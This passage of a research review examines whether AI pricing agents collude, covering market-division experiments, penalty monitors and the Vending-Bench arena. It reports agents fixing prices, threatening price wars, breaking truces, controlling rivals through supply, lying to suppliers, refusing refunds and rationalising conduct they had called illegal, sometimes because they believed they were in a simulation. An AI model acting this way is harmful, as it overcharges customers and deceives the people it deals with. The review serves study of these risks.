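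The evidence on how sellers shared the profit is stronger. In the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Claude's lead over Gemini was small, and the two tied in 14 of 20 runs. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, except that Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 to 0.12.

### Why the price leader earned less

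Gemini pulled prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when paired with them. In the pairing with DeepSeek, for example, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller serves about 20% of customers and each DeepSeek seller about 25%. A DeepSeek seller's margin is 7% smaller, but it sells 27% more, so it earns about 18% more.

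Economists have long expected price leaders to be at a disadvantage. Lee cites a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues in which a cartel sets the price and smaller outsiders accept it. The cartel has to limit its sales to keep the price up, while the outsiders can sell as much as they like at that price. Brown and MacKay's slow seller is in a similar position because it sets the high price and its rival undercuts it.

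But those leaders choose their price knowing that others will follow. It is less clear that Gemini did. It opened at exactly 3.00 all 220 times that Lee placed it in a market, which looks more like a habit than a calculation. In the market with DeepSeek, a Gemini seller that lowered its price from 1.85 to 1.79 would have earned about 12% more if nobody else had reacted. The risk of starting a price war could justify staying at 1.85, but Lee's results don't show that this was why it did.

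### Differences in goals, data and size

Keppo and colleagues found that several kinds of differences between sellers lowered prices. Their main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the two-seller logit market, with ten runs per setting and at most 1,000 periods per run.

| Sellers | Average price | Compared with the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers with the same data | 1.80 | 22% higher |
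| One patient, one interested only in current profit | 1.62 | 10% higher |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 1.58 | 7% higher |
| One 32-billion-parameter model, one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% higher |
| A language model and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% higher |
| A language model and a frozen Q-learning seller | 1.51 | 2% higher |

These results are compatible with Lee's. Lee gave every model the same goal and data, whereas the largest price drops here came from changing a seller's goal, data or type of algorithm. Mixing algorithms also restored competition among the simple learners that Bichler and colleagues tested. Using language models from different providers may protect customers less than these changes do.

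In the runs that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller with the lower price again earned more. The impatient seller charged 1.60 while the patient one charged 1.65. After detecting that its rival always charged 1.60, the seller with more data settled at 1.55. In the logit market, price gaps of this size give the cheaper seller 12% to 13% more profit than its rival. A seller doesn't need greater ability to earn more, since the impatient seller used the same model as its rival and differed only in its instructions.

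Pairing a larger model with a smaller one tests ability more directly. In the run described, the larger model charged about 1.82 for most of the first 344 periods, while the smaller one experimented more. Once the smaller model settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one cut its price to 1.75, which gives it about 15% more profit than a rival at 1.80. Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader, but it ended up in the more profitable position, which Lee's followers held. This is a single run with two models from the same family.

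Some of the reported fragility depends on how Keppo and colleagues measured it. They report that three patient sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more. But they compare all of these with the competitive price for two sellers, which is too high because the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Compared with the competitive price for the correct number of sellers, four sellers charged about 23% more and five about 15% more. The three sellers' average price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size.

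A lower price can also mean more successful collusion if sellers had been charging more than the monopoly price. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.93. Replacing one with an impatient seller lowered the average to 2.00. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, each seller's profit would rise from about 0.24 to 0.33, close to what each would earn in a cartel.

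### Platforms and shopping agents

A marketplace platform can decide which sellers get an advantage, for example by limiting how often they may reprice or what software they may use. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, a platform that benefits from its sellers' profits has reason to give some of them faster software and let them commit to pricing rules. This weakens competition without the sellers coordinating. If the platform also sells its own products, it has reason to keep the advantage for itself, and it would then dominate by controlling the terms on which others trade.

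Platforms and sellers may also gain together at the expense of customers who use shopping agents, AI programs that choose products for them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes research on what Affonso (2026) calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn complementary strategies for exploiting the agents' biases, without making any agreement.

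Suppose a shopping agent tends to choose the first product in a list. A platform that earns commission could learn to put expensive products first, and sellers could learn that products at the top of the list still sell at higher prices. Both would gain from the agent's weakness. Platforms and sellers aren't competitors here, so the high prices don't depend on punishing sellers who undercut.

### Temporary leads and lasting dominance

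Researchers have shown that some sellers can keep earning more than others while everyone's software stays the same, but not that a better algorithm brings lasting dominance. The online retailers' differences in speed and price persisted for about 18 months, but the fastest retailer's gain in market share was calculated with a model. In Lee's experiment, the profit gaps lasted until the end of the 200 periods, but they were modest. The DeepSeek sellers that did well against Gemini each had only about a quarter of the customers.

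Keppo and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of how long a lead lasts, because they ended each run once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Lee did not stop runs early, because a pilot had shown that doing so would miss later changes in some markets. The imbalance was more extreme in the GPT-5.6 Terra experiment described earlier, where one of two sellers took 96% of the profit, but that was a single run.

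None of these experiments let firms replace their software, though a losing firm normally could. But copying the winner's software may not help. DeepSeek sellers had a profit index of 0.87 when they competed with Gemini sellers, but only 0.24 when all four sellers used DeepSeek. If both Gemini sellers had switched to DeepSeek, their index would probably have fallen from 0.59 to about 0.24. Like Brown and MacKay's slow seller, they earned less than their rivals but more than they would have by copying them. Lee did not test what would happen if only one Gemini seller switched.

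## Sellers that divide a market between them

In most of the markets described so far, each seller offered a single product. Sellers with several products can also avoid competition through market division, in which each leaves some products or customers to a rival. Each seller then dominates the products it keeps, though neither dominates the whole market. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission treat agreements between competitors to divide a market as illegal.

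### Competition and division in numbers

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) sets up a small market that two sellers can divide between them. Each seller can make two products, A and B, and chooses how much of each to make, as in Cournot competition. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total amount the sellers make of it. Seller 1 makes A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while seller 2 makes B for 40 and A for 50. Each seller can make up to 100 units in total.

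With this demand, a seller's most profitable output of a product is

100 − its cost per unit − half the rival's output

If both sellers follow this rule, each makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. The table compares this competitive outcome with full division, in which each seller makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price for it.

| Situation | Own output, cheaper product | Own output, other product | Prices of the two products | Own profit | Rival's profit |
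|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 and 63.3 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| Full division | 60 | 0 | 70 and 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| One seller enters its rival's product | 60 | 20 | 70 and 60 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

Full division, in which each seller makes only the product it can make more cheaply, raises prices by 11% and profits by 25%. A single owner of both firms would choose the same division because it keeps production costs down. But either seller could gain 200 per round by making 20 units of its rival's product, so the division is unstable unless something deters entry. The threat of a permanent return to competition would be enough if the sellers value profit in the next round at more than 36% of the same profit in the current round.

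### How much specialisation is competitive

Even when sellers compete, each puts 64% of its output into the product that costs it less to make. Some specialisation is therefore a response to costs, and only a share above 64% suggests collusion.

Lin and colleagues measure specialisation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a seller's outputs divided by their average. With two products, this equals the difference between the outputs divided by their sum, so it is 0 for a seller that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a seller that makes only one. The competitive value in this market is 20/73.3, or 0.27.

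The benchmark depends heavily on costs. If each seller's more expensive product cost 70 per unit instead of 50, neither could profit by entering a market where its rival sells 60 units at a price of 70, so competition alone would produce complete specialisation.

### GPT-4o in 2024

Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now several generations old. Their main results are for GPT-4o. As in the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, the agents aimed for long-run profit, kept written plans and insights, and couldn't communicate. Each received the quantities, prices, market shares and profits from the previous 30 rounds. The agents weren't told how many competitors they had or that the game would end after 50 rounds.

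When each seller had a cost advantage in one product, the agents began to specialise almost immediately. The specialisation coefficient exceeded the competitive benchmark in all ten runs and reached 1 in some.

But the sellers often produced too much to profit from their dominance. In eight of the ten runs, each settled on roughly 80 units of the product it could make more cheaply and 5 of the other. At those quantities, each product sells for 57.5, less than the competitive price of 63.3, and each seller earns about 1,438, slightly less than under competition. Customers would therefore be better off than under normal competition.

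A seller also gives up little by staying out of its rival's product in this case. If the rival makes 80 units, the most profitable response is to make 10, which earns only 12.5 more than making 5. Overproducing the cheaper product is the more costly mistake, since cutting output from 80 to 57.5 would raise a seller's total profit by about 18%. In one run that Lin and colleagues describe, one seller learned to restrict its output like a monopolist, while the other continued to overproduce.

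These results are good evidence that the agents specialised more than competition predicts, but weak evidence that they formed a cartel. Lin and colleagues did not force a seller to start selling its rival's product to see whether the rival would retaliate, and at the usual quantities the sellers had no extra profit to protect.

Sellers with identical costs split production fairly evenly. Their specialisation coefficient was still significantly above the competitive value of zero, but it can't be negative, so any random variation in output pushes it up. Total output sometimes fell close to the monopoly level, which is better evidence of a cartel-like outcome because customers would pay more.

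In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues let the sellers set prices and invest in cheaper production. Each seller began with $8,500. A seller could lower a product's unit cost from $100 to $80 for $10,000, and then to $50 for another $10,000. Lower costs let a seller reach customers who couldn't afford the product before, so early profits could pay for further advantages.

One seller came to dominate both products in seven of ten runs. The sellers divided the products between them in two runs and charged the same high price for both in the other. The instructions had told agents that couldn't match a rival on one product to consider focusing on the other, so the two divisions may not have been spontaneous. The seven cases of dominance can be explained without coordination, since a seller that pulled ahead could afford investments that its rival couldn't.

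### Newer models under three sets of rules

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues returned to Lin and colleagues' quantity game with three models from 2025, namely GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested three pairs of identical models and three pairs from different providers, with 15 runs per pair under each of three conditions:

- The sellers had no rule against collusion.
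- A written notice in every prompt prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output.
- An outside program monitored the market and penalised signs of division.

This gave 90 runs per condition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their competitive levels. In this market, one seller putting more than 67% of its output into one product is enough for a grade of 2. The threshold is 74% for grade 3 and 84% for grade 4. Another set of thresholds applies to how unequally the sellers share the sales of each product.

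| Pair | Average grade, no rule | Average grade, written prohibition | Average grade, outside penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
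| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Without a rule, half the runs received the most severe grade. The written prohibition lowered this only to 44%, and outside penalties to 6%. Judging by the average specialisation figures, sellers put about 78% of their output into one product both without a rule and under the prohibition. With penalties, the share was 65%, almost the same as under competition.

Using models from different providers did not stop sellers from dividing the market, and it did not reliably lower prices in Lee's experiment either. Without a rule, mixed pairs averaged a grade of 3.22 and identical pairs averaged 2.98.

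As with GPT-4o, specialisation doesn't show whether customers paid more. The grades aren't based on price or profit, so a pair making 80 and 5 units would be graded severe even though it charged less than the competitive price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a large profit excess, but they compare profit over a whole run with competitive profit in a single round. Without a rule, a pair earned on average about 28 times what two competitive sellers would earn in one round. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the 2024 study, the pair earned little more than half of what competitive sellers would have earned over the whole run.

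### Why the prohibition did little

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a written rule doesn't restrain agents that have an incentive to break it. The notice warned that decisions might be monitored, but dividing the market brought no penalty, so it was as profitable as before.

The wording may also have been hard to follow. The notice prohibited "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors", but also told each agent to maximise its own firm's profit. Maximising profit in this market requires some specialisation, and the notice set no limit on how much was allowed. If a rival is already making 80 units of a product, a seller that makes only 10 is following the instruction to maximise profit, even though it appears to be ceding the product. The agents may have specialised without realising they were breaking the rule.

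Prohibitions have had very different effects on sellers that set prices. Keppo and colleagues found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5-mini sellers' prices to about 1.03–1.05, barely above their cost of 1 and far below the competitive price of 1.47. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' quantity game, pairs of the same model had a higher average grade under the prohibition than before it. This may be because a seller that sets prices can easily interpret "don't collude" as "charge less", while a seller that divides production between two products has no equally obvious response.

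*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents in a pricing duopoly to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and lowered the profit index from 0.44 to 0.19. When the prompt also included Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, the average price rose to 2.07, above the monopoly price, and the extra profit almost disappeared. The prohibition reduced the sellers' extra profit only by making them price badly, and customers paid more.

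### How the outside penalties worked

In the penalty condition, a program with fixed rules checked for sudden changes in the same direction, unusually similar quantities, high concentration and strong specialisation. It could issue a warning, then fines, and finally a temporary suspension that forced a seller's output to zero. The fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Sellers could reduce their penalties by diversifying for two rounds in a row.

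Penalties deter sellers from dividing a market only if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from division. In the worked example, full division earns a seller 356 more per round than competition. The lowest fine would take 630 of the seller's 1,800 profit, so it would outweigh the gain if the program imposed it in more than about 56% of rounds.

Sellers did not simply comply to avoid fines. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. On average, the first sanction took effect around round 5.

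The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because each agent also received a notice every round with its current status, the penalties it faced and advice to "diversify across commodities". The written prohibition contained no such feedback. Separating the two effects would require a condition with the notices but no fines, or one with fines but no advice.

Garra made that separation in the pricing experiment described earlier, where unexplained deductions from profit brought prices close to the competitive level. The deductions took about 5% of profit, and the sellers showed no clear sign in their written plans of having noticed a regulator. This suggests that a financial penalty can work without an instruction.

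But penalties don't always work. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* also tested a "warden" agent that fined the sellers, but the profit index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. A penalty has to be large and predictable enough for the sellers to connect it with what they did.

A penalty also has to target the right behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program penalised specialisation and concentration, the same measures that determine a run's grade. The lower grades therefore show that the agents did less of what the program penalised, but not that customers benefited. For example, sellers that moved from 80 and 5 units to the competitive quantities would raise prices by 10%.

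### Restricting output with only one product

Language-model sellers can also raise prices in a Cournot market without dividing it. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studied firms that all made the same product, so no firm could specialize in a product of its own. In each period, each firm chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs for that period.

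In nine runs with two GPT-4 agents, average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level, and prices at times exceeded double that level. The agents invested close to the most profitable amount but sometimes produced only half the competitive quantity. Unlike the GPT-4o sellers that divided two products, they restricted output and usually earned more than they would have under competition.

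The size of the price increase depends partly on the demand formula. In this market, customers always spend the same total amount, so halving output doubles the price. Two sellers acting together could keep increasing their profit by producing less and less, so there is no finite monopoly price to compare their results with.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. GPT-4 reached the competitive outcome in all three runs against a rival that always produced the competitive quantity. It did the same in all three runs against a program that chose its best response to the previous period. They also calculated that two best-responding programs, starting from any point in the runs, would have returned to competition within a few periods.

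This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find a profitable quantity when its rival was predictable, but weaker evidence of deliberate collusion. Another GPT-4 agent is harder to predict, and the calculation shows what best-responding programs would do but doesn't explain why the language models behaved differently. The best investment was almost always the maximum allowed, so an agent could choose well without understanding its rival. Deshpande and Jacobson did not force one seller to increase its output, which would have tested whether the other punished it.

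In tests with five firms, whose competitive market shares ranged from 5% to 35%, the four largest produced less than they would under competition, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The smallest firm produced more than its competitive quantity and earned more than twice its competitive profit. It gained the most in proportion to its size because the others kept the price up, whereas in a divided market each seller profits from its own restraint.

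Replacing the largest firm's agent with a best-responding program brought prices closer to the competitive level, and replacing the two largest firms' agents brought prices almost to that level. These firms increased output whenever it was profitable in the short run, so the remaining agents could no longer keep prices high by producing less. The intervention involved no prohibition or fine, but it required firms with 60% of the market to use the prescribed program. Deshpande and Jacobson acknowledge that regulators would find this hard to enforce in real markets, where demand is uncertain and conditions change.

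## Agents that can talk to their rivals

The GPT-4 firms in Deshpande and Jacobson's Cournot markets could influence each other only through how much they produced. The other sellers, traders and bidders described so far were similarly limited to prices, orders or bids. An agent with an email account can write to a competitor and propose a price.

Agents that email each other can agree in plain English to raise prices, and each then raises its price because the other promised to do the same. This collusion is explicit because it follows from an agreement, even if no person planned it and the owners supplied only a goal and a way to communicate. In Harrington's hypothetical case, the two pricing programs never communicated, so nobody had agreed to anything. An agreement between agents doesn't settle whether the law treats an agent's promise as its owner's.

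Agreeing on a price doesn't give sellers a reason to keep to it. A seller that has promised to charge $2.50 can win customers by charging $2.49, so explicit collusion can collapse without enforcement. Messages mainly make coordination faster. Q-learning sellers needed more than a million periods to settle on their prices, whereas a seller that can send email can propose a price and warn rivals what will happen if they undercut it, all in one message.

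In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied language-model sellers in a simulated market where sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, though their tendency to collude varied between models and with pressures such as oversight.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

The longest-running series of tests that let rival agents communicate comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, then scores it on its final bank balance. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and answer refund requests. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

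In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026), so the market resembles Bertrand competition with identical goods.

The agents weren't told to fix prices, but no one discouraged them from being ruthless. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes an instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance".

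### Price fixing in February and May

In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 against three rivals, which the business magazine Inc. identifies as the older Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 recruited all three into a cartel, in part by telling one rival that it was already coordinating with another. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" after the others raised their prices.

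In May, Claude Opus 4.8 competed with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It formed cartels less often than earlier Claude models, but it still fixed prices and agreed with rivals to divide the market. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and accepted a rival's proposal. It then raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. If a drink cost $1.50 and had sold for $2.00, that increase would raise the margin from $0.50 to $1.18.

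Opus 4.8 also tried to enforce its agreements. Andon Labs found that it frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price. In one email, it told a rival that it and another seller had deeper reserves, and that the rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". It offered to hold its own price if the rival restored the agreed one. This is the reward–punishment scheme of cartel theory. The threat is credible because, although a price war hurts every seller, one with more cash can survive it for longer.

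The Q-learning and GPT-4 sellers never announced a threat like this, so researchers had to infer any punishment from later prices. But a seller that threatens a price war may not start one. To show that the threat kept prices up, Andon Labs would have to force one seller to undercut its rivals in a copy of the game, as Tran and Yu did in their pricing experiments, and check that the seller lost money by doing so.

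### The agent that proposed every cartel

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 played five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in another business simulation that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests a difference but doesn't establish one, because two models equally prone to collude would still show a gap at least this large, in either direction, by chance about one time in ten.

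Part of the difference comes from how much the models communicated. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high, so email volume doesn't explain the whole difference.

In its written reasoning, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement with a rival that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs concludes that the model rationalises bad behaviour more than any other it has tested. The emails are enough to establish an agreement, whatever the model's reasons were.

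NeuronFeed, a news-summary site, describes another case, in which Fable 5 turned down an invitation to join a cartel, writing that it "can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices". Privately, it reasoned that matching its rivals' higher prices would probably be more profitable for everyone than undercutting them. If it then matched those prices, any collusion would be tacit, and customers would pay as much as if it had joined the cartel. Counting the agreements in agents' emails would miss this case, because it shows up only in the prices.

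### A price floor that lasted until the first sale

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Sol proposed the best-documented agreement. Reece (2026), quoting the technology site TechCrunch, reports that all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol suggested that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

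In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, Сизов (2026) describes what happened next. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It sent Sol an angry email but said it wouldn't report the undercutting to management, because it considered it competition rather than fraud. When Opus 5 lowered its price to $2.14 as well, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be penalised or disqualified.

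Matching the lower price was a weak deterrent. Suppose that at $2.15 each agent serves a third of the customers and earns 65 cents from each one, or 21.7 cents per customer in the market. If Sol charges $2.14, it serves everyone and earns 64 cents per customer, a gain of 42.3 cents. If the others match its price the next day, each agent earns 21.3 cents per customer in the market, only a third of a cent less than before. At that rate, the smaller margin would take 127 days to cancel out Sol's first-day gain.

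A real punishment could have been short. If all three had sold at cost for two days and then gone back to $2.15, Sol would have lost 43.3 cents, slightly more than it had gained. Such a punishment is one of Abreu's stick-and-carrot schemes. Opus 5 instead responded as any competitor would after losing its customers, so the July floor was explicit collusion without effective enforcement.

Sol's complaint was an attempt to bring in an outside enforcer. Real cartels normally can't do this, because no court will uphold an illegal agreement. Sol's attempt failed too, because management never acted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every message to management received the same automated reply that management might or might not act.

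Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. An agent that enters more truces has more to break, so these counts don't show which agent was least trustworthy. Opus 5 also recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

### A contest with a closing date

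The game's goal may have encouraged the agents to break their agreements. TechRepublic describes that goal as making more money than the other models, and a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally doesn't help anyone win. On the day Sol cut its price, it earned 64 cents per customer while its rivals earned nothing. The best plan for an agent that cares about rank may therefore be to persuade rivals to charge a high price and then undercut them. A firm that wants to maximise its own profit would have less reason to do this.

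The game also lasts exactly one year. On the last day, no one can punish a price cut, so each seller has reason to undercut. If everyone expects that, the threat of a price war doesn't deter anyone on the day before either, and likewise on every earlier day. Friedman's trigger strategy avoids this problem because firms in that theory never know that a given period is the last. The agents in the arena formed cartels anyway, so they evidently didn't reason back from the end. Real firms rarely know when their competition will end, which makes cartels easier to sustain than in the arena.

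### Whether the cartels paid

Proposing a cartel didn't reliably help an agent win. In June, Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in its arena games and finished last. TechFeed reports that the average final balances in July were about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The $11,182 that TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give for Opus 5 is its average from running a machine alone.

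The solo results allow a rough comparison. If cartels had protected agents from competition, the agents that colluded would probably have kept more of their solo earnings when they had rivals than those that didn't.

| Agent | Round | Price agreements | Solo balance | Arena balance | Arena as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | In all six games | $11,182 | About $7,000 | 63% |
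| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed a floor and broke it | $9,619 | About $7,400 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | None | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | None | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | None | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

The agents that colluded did no better by this measure than those that didn't. The comparison is crude, because rivals differed between rounds and balances also depend on supplier prices, refunds and stock. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across its six arena games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. Still, nothing in the balances suggests that price agreements were a large or dependable source of profit over a whole year. The balances don't measure how much customers overpaid while an agreement held.

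### Selling to a competitor

An agent that can trade with its rivals can also control their prices by becoming their supplier. A seller that depends on a competitor for stock can't profitably charge less than the competitor's wholesale price, and it risks having nothing to sell if it disobeys.

When a competitor was desperate for stock in February, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%, Claude World reports. At the lower markup, a drink that cost Opus 4.6 $1.50 would cost the rival $1.83. Opus 4.6 could then undercut the rival by charging between $1.50 and $1.83, and still make a profit where the rival would lose money. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, which raises their costs without Opus 4.6 selling them anything.

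Later models linked supply to retail prices more directly. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then dictate his prices. TechFeed reported that Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs reports that earlier Claude models used supply to dictate a competitor's prices, but it found no case of this in Opus 4.8.

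This kind of control would be market dominance as well as collusion. It solves the enforcement problem that broke the July price floor, because a supplier can punish one rival by ending that rival's discount, without lowering its own price or hurting sellers that kept to the agreement.

The evidence mostly shows attempts, and none of these agents is known to have kept a competitor dependent long enough to dominate the market. Opus 4.6 did sell at a markup, but Fable 5 only stated a plan, and it lost to both of its rivals. The simulation also allows a dependent rival to look for another supplier.

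### Agents that turned collusion down

The September round included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. In four games, none of them colluded. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If both had been equally likely to collude in any game, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 210 times. But the models' rivals had also changed, which matters because a cartel needs at least two willing members. Opus 5.5's thirty rejections suggest that the model itself behaved differently, but a game that put both models against the same rivals would be a better test.

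Opus 5.5 refused to collude, but it invented a price history to get a discount from a supplier and refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol also stayed out of cartels, but it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. In July, Opus 5 was joining cartels in the arena at about the time that Anthropic, according to TechFeed, described it as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A firm therefore can't infer from a model's general record of honesty whether it will fix prices.

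The reasons for refusing also matter, because a model that refuses out of fear of the consequences may accept once it believes that nobody will punish it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude on grounds of ethics and integrity. Andon Labs judged that when Opus 4.8 refused, it was usually because it feared the consequences. In one case, it called raising prices with a rival "risky and probably against the rules".

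### From vending machines to real firms

Each round in the arena has only a handful of games. Even the clean record in September leaves a lot of uncertainty, since an agent that colluded in half of all games would still avoid it in four straight games about 6% of the time. The arena also changes its line-up each time, and every agent always has email, so the results can't show how much of the price fixing depends on email. The games do show that several widely used models can propose, accept and break price agreements without being told to.

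The instruction to do whatever it takes is a reason to doubt that the results carry over. A model might reasonably take it as permission to play ruthlessly, and a careful firm wouldn't give its pricing agent that instruction. But the wording alone can't explain the behaviour, because GPT-5.5 played under the same rules as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and refused every proposal from Fable 5. Firms also give their agents profit targets, and in Fish and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 sellers, small changes in wording had large effects on prices.

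The lack of a penalty is a more serious limitation. Real price fixing can bring fines and prison sentences, but the arena's management never intervened. Opus 4.8's refusals suggest that at least some models would collude less if they expected punishment. TechRepublic argues that the ineffective management channel resembles a common failure in companies, where an agent has a strict profit target and nobody acts on its reports. It recommends prohibiting price coordination in the agent's instructions and having people review price changes above a set threshold. The earlier experiments with written prohibitions suggest that firms shouldn't rely on the prohibition alone.

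The most difficult objection is that the agents often recognise that they are in a simulation. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked this out, and Andon Labs found that Fable 5 often used it as an excuse, in one case reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. A model that fixes prices for imaginary customers might not do so for real ones, just as a person who bluffs in a board game isn't necessarily dishonest at work.

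Vending Times reports that Andon Labs' co-founder told an interviewer it is unclear whether models recognise that they are in an experiment. It is also unclear how recognising this affects their behaviour. Fable 5 called price fixing illegal even in a simulation and then pursued it, while Opus 4.8 considered what punishment the simulation might contain and sometimes stayed out of cartels as a result. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere, so Opus 5.5's refusals may not carry over to other settings. Awareness of the simulation makes both collusion and its absence weaker evidence of how models would act in real markets.

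A test in a real market would avoid the problem, but it could harm real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. The businesses include one that sells proof that Santa visited and another that prints funeral programmes the same day they are ordered. By December 2026, both had made only a few sales, at a loss. They sell unrelated products, so they don't yet compete for the same customers and have no reason to fix prices with each other.

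## Petrol stations and online shops

Many competing firms already use pricing software, so economists can look for its effects in real prices. No field study has yet observed autonomous learning programs colluding in a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence. It found that German petrol stations earned higher margins after every station in their small local market appeared to have adopted pricing software.

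Germany is a good place for such a study because stations have had to report every price change to a government unit since 2013, and must do so within a minute. The unit passes the prices on to comparison websites and apps, which help drivers find cheap petrol but also let a station's software spot a rival's price cut almost immediately.

### Working out who used software

Petrol brands and software companies are secretive about pricing technology, so the researchers didn't know which stations used it or when they had started. They looked instead for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list the four signs that they and their co-authors used:

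- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

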